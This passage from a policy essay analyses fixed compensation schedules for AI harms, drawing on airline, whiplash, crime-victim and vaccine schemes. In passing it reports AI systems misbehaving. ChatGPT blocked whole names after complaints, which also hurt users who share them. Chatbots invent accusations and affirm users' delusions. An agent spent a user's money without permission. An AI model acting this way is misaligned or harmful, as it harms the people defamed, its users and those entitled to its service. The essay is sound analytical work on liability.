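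The effect on departures rules out one kind of cheating, in which airlines publish longer flight times so that fewer flights count as late. The law reduced delays by 7.78 minutes on the least competitive routes and by 2.53 minutes on the most competitive. The journal version, *Can consumer rights improve on-time performance?* (Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski, 2023), reports about the same reduction in arrival delays, with the greatest reduction for long-established airlines.

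Most of the improvement came from small gains across all flights rather than fewer extreme delays, even though airlines pay only for long delays. The researchers attribute this to missed connections, since a short delay on one flight can make a passenger hours late at the final destination. The result is good evidence that fixed payments make firms more careful in general, but weaker evidence that they prevent the specific harm that triggers payment.

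La Voz de Lanzarote reports a larger estimate, from a study presented at an event that a passenger rights association helped to organize. By that estimate, the law prevents 8,400 years of accumulated delay each year. For a billion passengers, that is a little over four minutes each, so the effect per passenger seems to be about the same as in the smaller estimate.

The payments are high compared with ticket prices and with usual estimates of what passengers' time is worth. They have been high enough to support claims agencies, which pursue airlines for a share of the payment and have raised the claim rate. The rules cost airlines an estimated 0.6% or more of their revenue. Airlines have lobbied for years to weaken them, and in July 2026 the European Parliament (2026) confirmed a reform that keeps compensation after a three-hour delay.

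Claims agencies could do the same for AI harms, but these can be harder to discover and prove than a late flight, which the passenger notices and public records confirm. Lind found out about the chatbot's accusation only because the letting agent told her. An agency could search for such errors by asking chatbots about its clients, although perhaps nobody else would ever have seen the false statements it found.

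### The parents who paid to be late

Higher benefits also seem to have reduced deaths in American workplaces, but a well-known experiment suggests that a small payment can do more harm than no payment. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

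Late collections at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. When the centres dropped the fine after week 16, parents kept coming late at the higher rate. Lateness at the other four centres hardly changed.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, until the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. Or they may not have known what the centre would do to a parent who was often late, and concluded from the small fine that nothing worse would happen.

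The explanation based on guilt applies poorly to companies, although their engineers may well feel guilty. The other explanation is more worrying for a schedule. Without a schedule, a developer faces a few lawsuits of unpredictable size, and a jury might award millions. If a schedule set compensation at €10,000 and removed the right to sue, the developer in the worked case would instead owe about €100,000 a year. A cautious company might have paid for the fact check to avoid the unknown risk, but would drop it once it knew the bill.

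Evidence on how companies respond to fines is mixed. American airlines can be fined for keeping passengers on a grounded plane for more than three hours on domestic flights. Ehime University's *Are Penalties a Deterrent or a “Price”?* describes research by Hideki Fukui, Martin Dresner and Chikage Miyoshi, who compared fined and unfined airlines during severe weather. Fined airlines improved modestly, often not for long, and some got worse. The effect was weaker when the fine was small compared with the airline's net income. In follow-up work, larger fines were followed by fewer delays above three hours, again mostly for a short time, and delays just under the limit may have become more common.

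These results fit the formula fairly well. A payment that is too small changes little, even though a company notices it. The results also suggest that a single increase is not enough, because companies' attention fades.

### Selling permission to harm

Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes prices from sanctions. A price is what a person pays to do something the law permits, such as parking at a meter. A sanction is a penalty for doing something the law forbids, such as parking in front of a fire station. People respond to prices gradually, so a higher meter charge reduces parking slightly. They respond to sanctions abruptly, because staying just inside the rule avoids the whole penalty.

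Cooter derives a test from this. If officials can measure the harm but do not know the best way to prevent it, they should set a price and let people find the cheapest precaution. If they know what people should do but cannot measure the harm, they should forbid anything else and set a sanction high enough to make people comply. The exact size of the sanction matters little, as the fault rule in the worked case shows.

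A schedule under strict liability is a list of prices, so it suits harms that somebody can value. Estimates of harm to privacy and reputation vary so much by method that a price could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Sanctions need a standard of conduct, but regulators would struggle to write a good one for building a language model. Cooter's test therefore gives no clear answer for most AI harms, and a mixture of prices and sanctions is more sensible than either alone. The schedule could price the errors that remain after reasonable care, and the law could sanction developers that omit any of a few well-understood precautions.

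Many people object to putting any price on these harms, because they think a tariff lets a company buy the right to defame Lind, who never agreed to sell it. Defenders can reply that the law already accepts accidents that would cost too much to prevent. Car makers know that some of their cars will kill people, but people don't generally think they have bought a licence to kill. The developer in the worked example likewise leaves 80 people harmed each year because preventing 60 of those cases would cost €50,000 each.

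That reply holds for errors that nobody can foresee in detail. It fails once the developer knows that its model is falsely accusing Lind and lets it continue, because the developer is then choosing to harm a known person for money. Cooter's test favours a sanction when the rule is easy to state, as it is here. The developer must stop the false statement within a set time, and a court can order it to do so. Under a schedule, courts should still be able to make such orders alongside the payment, as the Dresden judges did when they told Meta to stop its tracking and compensate users. The schedule should not cover deliberate acts, such as selling a tool designed to make sexual images of real people.

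Polinsky and Shavell point out that punitive damages against corporations often fall on shareholders and customers and do little to the employees at fault. People who want somebody punished would get more from rules that penalize managers personally than from a larger tariff amount.

### What developers can do about false statements

A payment can only encourage a developer to take precautions that exist. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a language model produces text by predicting likely next words. It is usually accurate about people who appear often in its training data, but it may guess about others. An early version of ChatGPT stated that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, when he had only written about the subject. The next version did not make this mistake.

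No measure seems to fully prevent a model from making things up, but several reduce the risk. A developer can restrict the model to quoting existing sources or have it look up documents before it answers. It can train the model on people's judgments of its answers, train it not to answer when it does not know, and filter the output before the user sees it. Restricting the model to quotes is the safest of these measures against invention, but it removes most of what makes a chatbot useful.

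Developers decide how much their training rewards a model for attempting an answer when it has little information. If a developer had to pay for each false statement, it would have more reason to train the model to decline questions about people in those cases.

### When developers block too much

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever its answer would have included certain names, among them David Mayer, Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and it restored that name. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had been jailed over a bribery scandal that he had exposed. Turley, a law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him.

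Blocking a name costs a developer little and prevents a repeat of the error, but it affects everybody who shares the name. When ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used it to sort the class register. Blocking also helps only people who have already complained. A tariff would direct precautions to the same people, because a developer expects to pay nearly everyone who has threatened to sue but very few of those who do not know about the error. Regular checks on a random sample of names would better protect people who have not complained.

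Even an amount that exactly matches the harm can lead a developer to block too much, partly because users bear some of the cost of blocking. The worked case assumed that the developer would bear the whole €3 million cost of refusing questions about named people, as it might if users cancelled their subscriptions. If it bore only €0.5 million and users lost the rest in convenience, the refusals would save it €0.6 million in expected payments at €200,000 a claim. The developer would therefore introduce them, and society would be €2.4 million a year worse off.

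The American rule on grounded planes may have had a similar effect. Fines can reach $27,500 per passenger, or more than $4 million for a plane with 150 passengers. Reported cases of planes held beyond the limit fell from nearly 700 in the year before the rule to 20 in the year after it. But an airline can avoid the fine by cancelling the flight, and it bears only part of the passengers' resulting losses. *Flight cancellation as a reaction to the tarmac delay rule* (Fukui and Nagata, 2014) estimates that pre-emptive cancellations by airlines under investigation affected about 308,900 passengers.

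Other evidence on cancellations is less clear. *Airline Passenger Protections*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), linked the rule to more cancellations, but its data ended with the first summer and did not establish the cause. The transport department pointed to a January 2014 study that found relatively little impact, according to Fortune (2016).

A schedule could discourage blocking by paying people whose names a chatbot refuses to process without good reason, but the harm is slight and the claims would be numerous. It would be simpler to set low amounts for minor errors and reserve high amounts for statements that do serious damage, such as accusations of crime. The developer would then have a reason to check those statements and little reason to refuse a question about where somebody went to school.

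Companion chatbots have the opposite problem, because a precaution can cost the developer more than it costs society. Suppose a company could train its chatbot to stop agreeing with delusions. The work would cost €1 million and prevent €3 million of harm, but the company would also lose €4 million in subscriptions from users who liked being agreed with. The company would refuse to do it even if its expected liability equalled the harm, since it would lose €5 million to avoid €3 million in liability. Some of the lost revenue would come from people like the man with bipolar disorder, who would be better off without the service. Requiring the safeguard from every company would probably work better than a higher tariff, because users could not then move to a competitor whose chatbot still agreed with them.

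## How finely to divide the harms and when to revise the amounts

In the fact check example, every false statement did €10,000 of harm. In practice the harm varies, since an invented fraud conviction can lead to someone losing their home and an invented birthplace usually does no harm. A drafter can set a separate amount for each degree of harm or a single amount equal to the average. Using more amounts brings payments closer to the actual harm, but gives the two sides more to argue about.

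### One amount or two

Suppose that 90% of a model's false statements do €500 of harm and the other 10% do €50,000. The average is

0.9 × €500 + 0.1 × €50,000 = €5,450.

Suppose also that the model makes 1,000 false statements a year and that every victim collects. If the schedule pays a flat €5,450, the developer owes €5.45 million a year, which equals the total harm. A filter that stops a tenth of the mild statements and a tenth of the grave ones would save the developer €545,000 and prevent €545,000 of harm. The flat amount therefore gives the developer the right incentive to prevent incidents in general.

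A schedule that sets the same amount for grave and mild harms gives the developer no incentive to make a grave harm milder. Suppose the developer could search its logs for grave statements and write to the readers before they act. Each correction would reduce a €50,000 harm to €500. If the service cost €1 million a year and reached the readers in time in half of the 100 grave cases, it would prevent almost €2.5 million of harm. The table shows the developer's yearly costs in millions of euros.

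| | Flat amount of €5,450 | Separate amounts of €500 and €50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments without the correction service | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| Payments with the correction service | 5.45 | 2.98 |
| Payments plus the cost of the service | 6.45 | 3.98 |

The developer would lose €1 million by running the service under the flat amount, but gain about €1.5 million under separate amounts. The flat amount also gives the developer an incentive to use the wrong filters. A filter that caught only minor errors, such as wrong birthplaces, would save the developer €5,450 for each €500 of harm it prevented.

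Separate amounts add expense because somebody has to decide which one applies. *Settlement Bargaining and the Design of Damage Awards* (Spier, 1994) models an injurer who can reduce both the probability and the severity of an accident. Only the victim knows how bad the harm is, though a trial can verify it at a cost. Awards that follow the actual harm lead the injurer to take the right precautions, but the two sides disagree more often, so more cases reach court. Flat awards save much of that expense but lead to too little precaution. Spier concludes that awards should follow the harm when litigation is cheap and be flat when it is expensive.

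In the example, the correction service brings a net gain of €1.475 million a year, or €1,475 for each of the 1,000 claims. If sorting a claim into the right category costs the two sides less than that on average, two amounts are better than a single flat amount. If sorting costs €2,000, the flat amount is better, even though the developer will then not intervene in grave cases.

Legal bills leave out the distress of making a claim. The Public Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026) reports that 76% of surveyed people who had dealt with British government compensation schemes found the claim process itself distressing or retraumatizing. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Still, a schedule that asks people to document their suffering in fine detail will probably add to it.

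### Differences that a developer cannot foresee

Precise awards improve care only if injurers know, when they choose their precautions, how much harm they are likely to do (Kaplow and Shavell 1996, *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*). Such awards can also prompt injurers to study a risk before they act. But if injurers cannot know about a difference between victims, it cannot affect what they do, so measuring it afterwards does not improve safety. Claimants and defendants will spend money on measuring it anyway, because every euro of proven harm is a euro the defendant must pay the claimant. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the parties often spend more on proof than is good for society.

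Suppose a chatbot makes the same false accusation about two people, and each hears about it from a landlord. One is annoyed for a day. The other was once homeless and cannot sleep for months. The developer had no way to treat the two statements differently, so paying both people the average loss gives it the same incentive as paying each their exact loss. But the developer could tell an accusation of fraud from a wrong birthplace, and could often tell from the conversation that the user was a landlord choosing a tenant.

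A schedule for AI harms should separate cases by facts that the developer can influence, including facts that it could have discovered at a reasonable cost. If the schedule left out discoverable facts, developers would benefit from not looking for them. For example, a company that never tested how its companion chatbot responds to delusions could argue that it had no idea how severe the harm would be.

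The formerly homeless victim would still receive too little, so she needs the right to prove a larger loss, which a schedule under Article 82 of the GDPR would probably have to allow anyway. Only the few people with unusually severe harm would then need expensive individual assessments.

### An illustrative grid

The grid below applies this rule to the three kinds of harm and borrows some of its dividing lines from the Milan and Australian scales. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on AI liability, lists fair and effective compensation among the questions scholars have not studied enough. The sums in the grid are invented, and a real drafter would need court awards, surveys or health data to set them.

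| Harm | €500 | €5,000 | €50,000 | What separates the bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Minor false statement, or a serious one that the developer corrected before the reader relied on it | Serious accusation that a reader believed, with no lasting consequence | Serious accusation that cost the person a job or a home | Gravity of the accusation, and how soon the reader learned that it was false |
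| Privacy | Ordinary details, such as a phone number, revealed to one person | Sensitive details, such as medical treatment, revealed to one person | Sensitive details exposed to the public | Sensitivity of the data, and how many people could copy them |
| Mental health | Weeks of distress without a diagnosable illness | New or worsened illness lasting up to six months | New or worsened illness lasting longer | Duration of the harm |

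Maria Lind belongs in the middle band, because the letting agent believed the accusation of fraud for a week and then rented her the flat. The neighbour whose treatment for alcoholism a chatbot revealed to one user also belongs there. The man with bipolar disorder would be in the top privacy band if the companion app exposed his conversations on an open web page.

The same three sums apply to all three harms, so nobody gains by arguing that a privacy harm was really a harm to reputation. The jumps between bands are large, though, and a claimant just below the last boundary would gain €45,000 by crossing it. Adding bands would shrink the jumps but create more boundaries to dispute.

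The mental health row follows the rule least well. A developer can shorten an illness by training the chatbot to notice warning signs and stop making things worse, but how long the illness lasts also depends on the person's history and treatment. A band based on whether the user had shown clear signs of illness in the conversation would target the developer's conduct better. But it would pay two equally ill people different sums, which is hard to defend as compensation.

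### How claimants and developers would exploit the bands

Claimants have a reason to describe their harm so that it reaches a higher band. The English whiplash tariff provides a rare test of whether this changes claims. Under the 2021 tariff, 12 months of neck pain paid £1,320 and 13 months paid £2,040, and some people told the government that doctors were now predicting more 13-month recoveries. The Ministry of Justice's *Statutory Review of the Whiplash Injury Regulations 2021* (2024) compared medical reports from 2019–20 with those from 2023–24 and found almost the same spread of durations. The biggest change was a 3% rise in the three-to-six-month band. Longer injuries also brought more money before the tariff, so exaggeration could have been equally common in both periods, and the comparison would not detect it.

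Claimants could probably raise their compensation more easily by reporting injuries outside the tariff than by getting a doctor to predict a longer recovery. When a predicted recovery time overlapped two bands, claimants asked for the higher band and insurers offered the lower. The ministry blamed these disputes on unclear medical reports and kept the bands as they were.

Claimants would find it hardest to influence the bands in the grid that depend on a developer's logs, such as the one for a phone number revealed to one user. Other bands would be easier to influence. To fake the loss of a flat, for example, a friend could pose as a landlord, ask the chatbot about the claimant and then say that the flat had gone to someone else. A claimant who had been distressed for weeks could gain €4,500 by getting a diagnosis.

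Developers have more control over the harm, so they can steer it towards bands with lower payments. Suppose the top reputation bands covered only accusations of a crime. A model trained to avoid them might answer that people have raised concerns about Lind's finances. The letting agent might still turn her down, but the developer would owe only €500. A developer could also send its corrections to an inbox that nobody reads, or make a companion chatbot end the conversation at the first mention of illness, which could leave a lonely user worse off. US airlines may have responded similarly to fines, with more delays just under the limit.

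This can happen without anyone at the company planning it. If engineers adjust a model until the company's payments fall, some of the changes they keep will merely shift harm into categories with low scheduled payments.

Harms missing from the schedule would cost a developer the least. Britain's criminal injuries scheme, which pays victims of violent crime from public funds, covers an injury only if its tariff describes it, according to CICA's *Criminal injuries compensation*, a guide from the authority that runs the scheme. The MP Laurence Turner told Parliament that an attempted robbery left him with concussion, a dislocated arm, a shattered joint in his hand and some permanent loss of movement. The only injury that qualified was a scar from the surgery, for which he received £1,000 (Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Injuries Compensation* (2025)). Omissions could matter more in a schedule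 for AI harms because a developer, unlike a violent attacker, might well read it before deciding what to fix.

Drafters can make this harder by defining each band by the harm's effect. A band for "a statement that would lead an ordinary landlord to refuse a tenant" covers both the hint about Lind's finances and the invented conviction. They can also add an entry for any other harm of similar gravity, which an assessor would place by comparing it with the listed ones. Amounts for unlisted harms would be harder to predict, but if claims under that entry increased, drafters could use them to decide what to add to the list.

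### What happens when nobody revises the amounts

Until the 1990s, awards under the British criminal injuries scheme followed the damages that courts gave for similar injuries. The statutory scheme that replaced the original one introduced a tariff and broke that link, according to *Compensating deserving victims of violent crime* (2018). After that, awards increased only when ministers raised the tariff.

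Turner told Parliament that the lowest payment to crime victims has been £1,000 since 1992 and had lost 54% of its real value by April 2025. Restoring that value would have meant raising the payment to about £2,170. The maximum has been £500,000 since April 1996. If it had risen with consumer prices, it would have reached £1,015,284, according to *Crime victims’ compensation lags 30 years behind inflation* (2026) by APIL, an association of claimants' lawyers.

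Leaving the amounts unchanged saves the government money, and correcting them becomes more expensive the longer it waits. The scheme received over 47,000 new claims in 2025–26, the most since its current version began in 2012 (CICA, *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*). In April 2025 the government abandoned a planned wholesale review, which disappointed the Victims' Commissioner (*Victim compensation scheme*).

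Taxpayers fund that scheme, so its low payments do not make any attacker less careful. If developers paid for the schedule, inflation would also gradually remove their incentive to take care. The developer in the earlier example buys the fact check if the tariff amount is at least €150,000. If prices rose 3% a year and the amount stayed at €200,000, its real value would fall below €150,000 in the tenth year. A developer whose costs had kept pace with prices would then save money by dropping the check.

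### Three ways to revise them

The simplest remedy is to raise every amount each year with a price index, as Washington State does and as the Victims' Commissioner has proposed for British crime victims. The choice of index matters. The figures in the guidelines that English judges use for most injuries recently rose by about 22%, based on the retail prices index. The justice ministry raised the whiplash tariff by about 15% using the consumer prices index, because the national statistics office considers that the retail index overstates inflation. Injuries outside the tariff therefore became more valuable relative to those inside it, which gave claimants another reason to report them. Indexing also preserves any mistake in the original amounts.

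A periodic review, such as the whiplash tariff's review every three years, can correct such mistakes. To protect the sums between reviews, ministers added a margin for expected inflation to the first tariff, so early claimants received slightly more than the intended value. Prices then rose faster than forecast, and later claimants received less. The 2025 increase uses the same method, with inflation forecast to May 2027, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2024).

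A review may not change the amounts if nobody has to act on it. Ireland's judges adopted guidelines for injury awards in 2021. In February 2025 their governing body, the Judicial Council, proposed a 16.7% rise to match inflation, which would have taken the highest award from €550,000 to €642,000. The council was originally supposed to update the guidelines itself, but after a Supreme Court ruling the changes need parliament's approval (Irish Legal News' *Inflation-linked increase in personal injury awards to be vetoed*). The justice minister decided not to seek that approval, so the rise lapsed without a vote (RTÉ's *Controversial 16.7% personal injury award increase will not go ahead*).

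Some Irish judges have since allowed for inflation themselves. One acknowledged that the new figures were not law but thought it reasonable to consider inflation "in a general sense" (Irish Legal News' *Woman struck by van while standing in parking space awarded €170,564*). In November 2026 another took the unadopted figures into account when he awarded a woman €83,000 for a fall on uneven paving (The Irish Times' *Woman awarded €83,000 after 16mm difference in paving slabs caused trip* (2026)). That month a businessman was asking the High Court to rule on the government's failure to bring in the increase (The Irish Times' *Businessman challenges Government’s failure to implement personal injuries guidelines* (2026)).

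Claimants now have to guess how far each judge will go, though guidelines are supposed to remove that uncertainty. The government has responded with a draft bill that would move reviews from every three years to every five (Law Society of Ireland's *PI guidelines to be reviewed every five years* (2026)). Having the increase take effect unless parliament voted against it would have avoided much of the trouble, because the increase would then have gone through even under a minister who preferred to do nothing.

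The third method, recalculating the amounts from claims data, needs better records than most governments keep. British ministers had promised to consider an early review of the whiplash tariff after one year, but in 2022 they found they had far too little information from the courts to do one. Even for the 2024 review, the courts had no full central database of what judges had awarded, so staff searched court files by hand for a sample of 100 claims from four courts. A schedule for AI harms would start with very few claims, while the whiplash scheme had hundreds of thousands a year.

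Claims data are also limited because most people settle for the tariff amount once a tariff exists, so the average settlement mainly repeats the figure the drafters chose. The data can still show, for example, how many people claim and in which bands. The most informative number would be how many claimants in each band prove a larger loss. If a third of the people in Lind's band did so, the amount would almost certainly be too low.

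The three methods can work together. Amounts could rise automatically each year with consumer prices unless the legislature votes to stop the increase. A yearly review could cover only the categories, because chatbots change much faster than prices do. A full recalculation could wait until there were enough claims, if the law required developers and courts to report them from the first day.

Each revision also needs a starting date. The new whiplash amounts apply only to accidents on or after 31 May 2025. This rule is simple because a crash happens on one day. But the conversations that led to the relapse of the man with bipolar disorder went on for a month. If the amounts changed halfway through, the schedule would need a rule for whether his harm began with the first conversation or on the day he stopped taking his medication.

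## Who may claim, on what proof, and who decides

A fixed schedule sets the amount of compensation, but a claimant must still show that she is entitled to it. The schedule could require her to prove an event, such as a chatbot giving somebody a false answer about her. It could instead require a doctor's diagnosis or proof that the developer breached a duty. Under each of these rules, some people whom the AI system did not harm would receive compensation, and some whom it did harm would not.

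### Whom each trigger would get wrong

The table uses three familiar cases: Maria Lind, whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud; the neighbour whose alcoholism treatment a chatbot revealed; and the man with bipolar disorder who relapsed after a companion chatbot confirmed his delusions.

| Trigger | Harm | Wrongly paid | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven event | Reputation | A man whose only reader knew at once that the answer was false | Lind, if the letting agent had turned her down without saying why |
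| Proven event | Privacy | A woman whose address the reader already had | The neighbour, who never learns of the conversation |
| Proven event | Mental health | A user whom the chatbot flattered once and who came to no harm | A user who fell ill over months of conversation in which no single answer stands out |
| Diagnosis | Reputation | A woman whose depression began before the accusation | Lind, who was frightened and ashamed but not ill |
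| Diagnosis | Privacy | A man whose anxiety began before the leak | The neighbour, unless the exposure makes him ill |
| Diagnosis | Mental health | A user whose depression came from losing her job | A user who is ill but cannot afford a psychiatrist |
| Breach of duty | Reputation | A man about whom a careless developer's model made a false statement that nobody read | Lind, if the developer had taken every precaution the law requires |
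| Breach of duty | Privacy | A user whose data a company kept a week too long, without anybody looking at them | The neighbour, if the model drew its conclusion from posts it could lawfully use |
| Breach of duty | Mental health | A user of an app without safeguards who would have relapsed anyway | The man who relapsed, if the app had the required safeguards and they failed |

An event is the best trigger for compensation over false statements, because an assessor can compare the claim with the saved text. The schedule entry should also require that a reader believed the statement, as the case of the radio host Mark Walters showed. A diagnosis is useful only for mental harm. A breach of duty is the best trigger for privacy claims, because a regulator that uncovers an unlawful practice can find victims who would never have discovered it.

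The breach trigger also depends on how the law defines carelessness. American courts often treat a firm as careless if it omitted a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, would add the social value of AI to the cost side, so that a developer is careless only if

P × L > B + U,

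where P is the probability of the harm, L its size, B the cost of the precaution and U the social value. In the fact check example, B is €0.9 million a year and the check prevents €1.2 million of harm, so a developer without it is careless. If a court put U at €0.5 million, the developer would no longer be careless and its victims would receive nothing. That result is hard to defend, because a chatbot with a fact check keeps almost all of its social value. Any value that a precaution does destroy is already part of its cost.

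### What caused the illness

Mental illness is common, so many chatbot users will fall ill whatever the chatbot does. US government surveys find that about one adult in twelve has a major depressive episode each year. A chatbot with ten million typical American adult users would have about 830,000 depressed users a year even if it were harmless. If a diagnosis and a subscription were enough to claim compensation, the developer would owe money to all of them.

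Suppose that 10,000 users of a companion app would fall ill in a year without it, and that 12,000 actually do. The app has caused 2,000 illnesses, but nobody can tell which. If R is the number of illnesses divided by the number expected without the app, the chance that the app caused any one of them is

(R − 1) ÷ R.

Here R is 1.2, so the chance that the app caused a given claimant's illness is one in six. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and on these figures alone every claimant would lose. The table compares that rule with two alternatives, using €5,000 per illness from the illustrative grid. The harm the app caused is 2,000 × €5,000, or €10 million.

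| Rule | People paid | Payment each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant must show that the app was the more likely cause | 0 | €0 | €0 |
| The law presumes that the app caused every illness | 12,000 | €5,000 | €60 million |
| Each payment is proportional to the chance that the app was the cause | 12,000 | €833 | €10 million |

Only proportional payment charges the developer the right total. But the 2,000 real victims each receive only a sixth of what they lost, and about €8.3 million goes to people the app did not harm. A British scheme for nuclear workers with cancer already works this way. It pays in full when the chance that radiation at work caused the cancer is at least 50%, and reduces the payment in steps to a quarter at 20%. Below 20% it pays nothing, so the app's users, whose chance is about 17%, would narrowly miss out.

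Better evidence can separate users at high risk from the rest. Suppose the developer's logs show that the chatbot repeatedly endorsed some users' delusions, and that 400 of these users fell ill when 100 would have done so anyway. R is then 4, and the chance that the chatbot caused any one user's illness is 75%. Under a presumption of causation, all 400 would be paid, including the 100 who would have fallen ill anyway. A presumption makes sense for groups whose risk has more than doubled, and proportional payment is better for everyone else.

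Long use is a poor substitute for such evidence. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. A log can at least show whether a user's warning signs came before the long conversations.

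A claimant's existing illness complicates the calculation further. English and American courts generally hold that wrongdoers must take their victims as they find them, so a developer could not escape liability by arguing that bipolar disorder made the man easier to harm. It could argue that he would soon have relapsed anyway. Even then, the chatbot might have brought the relapse forward from December to March, and he would have lost nine months of health. The yearly total of relapses would be the same in both cases, so the formula can understate how many people an app has harmed.

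### Presumptions and access to the logs

A schedule for AI harms could adapt the presumption of causation used in the American vaccine injury programme. The programme's Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period within which the first symptom must appear. If a claimant's injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless somebody proves another cause. An AI entry might read "psychotic relapse within four weeks of conversations in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion". The developer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the claimant had stopped taking their medication before those conversations began.

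To use such an entry, claimants need a record of the conversations. Adam Raine's parents found his on his phone, but another user may have deleted theirs, and Lind never had the letting agent's. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A schedule would need to give whoever assesses claims the same power, and a refusal would also have to create a presumption that the product caused the harm. For Lind's claim, the assessor could ask for only the sentence about her and leave the rest of the agent's conversation private.

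Deleting logs quickly protects users as well as the developer, and a presumption against the developer whenever a log is missing would encourage companies to keep intimate conversations for years. It would be safer to let users download their own conversations, freeze the logs after a complaint, and keep a limited record of conversations that the developer's safety systems flag. Developers can search for warning signs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people if it had 800 million users. Those signs are neither diagnoses nor evidence that the chatbot was responsible.

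### Proof for a whole group at once

Privacy claimants could avoid having to prove how they were individually affected if the law treated the developer's practice itself as the harm. An article on Transformative Private Law, based on a keynote address in Amsterdam in December 2025, makes this argument about Article 82 of the GDPR. It defines non-material damage as harm to a value that the law protects, such as autonomy or dignity. On this view, a company causes such damage by treating people's data as a resource for its own gain. The article classes the consequences, such as identity theft, a damaged reputation or anxiety that keeps somebody from working, as material harm.

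People who suffered consequences must each prove them. To find that a practice violated a value, a court needs only evidence of the practice and of how it interfered with that value. The finding covers everyone whose data the company used, and none of them has to produce medical records. In the Australian leak, all 9,258 detainees could have qualified, instead of the 1,297 who described their suffering. A court could still put people who lost money into a separate group.

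One objection is that a single set of documents would prove both the breach and the damage, which the EU's Court of Justice treats as separate conditions. The article argues that treating every loss of control as damage would erase this distinction, because every unlawful use of data takes away some control. Its proposal would therefore compensate people only when the practice violated a protected value.

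That answer works for minor breaches, such as incomplete paperwork about data that a company handled lawfully. It is much weaker for secret tracking, where the facts that make the practice unlawful also make it exploitative, and the company could not defend itself by showing that a particular user was unharmed. Accidental leaks are also a problem, because the article counts the exposure of medical data as a violation, but a company gains nothing by leaking conversations, so the example does not fit the article's own definition. That definition would also conflict with the Court's case law on loss of control and with its treatment of well-founded fear as non-material damage.

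A legislature could settle some of these questions by listing the practices that entitle everybody affected to a basic payment. The Dresden judges came close to such a rule in the Instagram cases.

### No-fault funds proposed for AI

Most proposals for no-fault compensation address a different obstacle, the difficulty of showing who was careless. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would create guarantee schemes, modelled on the funds that protect bank deposits, to pay when a lawsuit would be hopeless because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or when suing would be too expensive or complex. In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran (2025) proposes a state-backed scheme modelled on vaccine compensation. It would cover harm from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision with temporary exemptions from some rules. Tran argues that the state shares responsibility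 for the risk because it designs and supervises these trials.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran's 2026 successor to that paper, examines harm that crosses borders. It is more cautious about public money, warning that taxpayers could bear the losses while companies kept the profits. Haykel, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats no-fault funds as one of several tools. The table compares the four publications.

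| Proposal | Who pays in | Who decides | Harm without physical injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI companies only, in advance, with higher contributions for riskier firms | Existing regulators in each sector, with a right of appeal | Left open |
| Tran | The state | A non-adversarial scheme, with no decision-maker named | Not specified |
| *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* | Possibly private insurers, then national funds, then groups of states | No specific design | Discusses a false accusation by a chatbot but sets no rule |
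| Haykel | Developers, by implication | Fund administrators, not further specified | Examples are financial, such as unauthorized payments |

None of these proposals would clearly pay Lind or the neighbour. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note a widespread view that guarantee funds should cover only substantial losses, which would exclude most harm to privacy and reputation. They suggest basing contributions to a fund on the awards claimants could have won in court. Courts have made so few awards for false statements by chatbots that the fund would need a compensation schedule before it could set contributions.

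Haykel writes that a fund need only verify that harm occurred and that it belongs to a covered category. That is enough for the reporter whose money an OpenAI agent spent on eggs, because the payment record shows both the loss and its cause. If a fund applied the same test to depression, it would pay people whose illness had nothing to do with AI. Under Tran's scheme, claimants would not have to prove fault, negligence or a defect, but somebody would still have to decide whether the AI system caused the harm.

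Haykel warns that if membership in an AI compensation fund were voluntary, the safest developers would leave to avoid subsidizing the others. Erdélyi and Erdélyi favour compulsory membership for a similar reason. Their proposal builds on the legal scholar Tracy Pearl's plan to compensate victims of self-driving cars, which would admit manufacturers only if they shared data. An AI fund could likewise make access to logs a condition of membership.

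The American oil spill fund, Haykel's example, suggests how to pay victims quickly and still charge the company responsible. It compensates them when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund could pay Lind within weeks and bill the developer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* takes its layered model from nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, cover begins with at least €700 million of private insurance, followed by at least €500 million of national cover and €300 million from the member states together. Small claims like Lind's would rarely need more than the first layer, and insurers have already begun to cover losses from chatbot errors.

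### How the American vaccine programme performs

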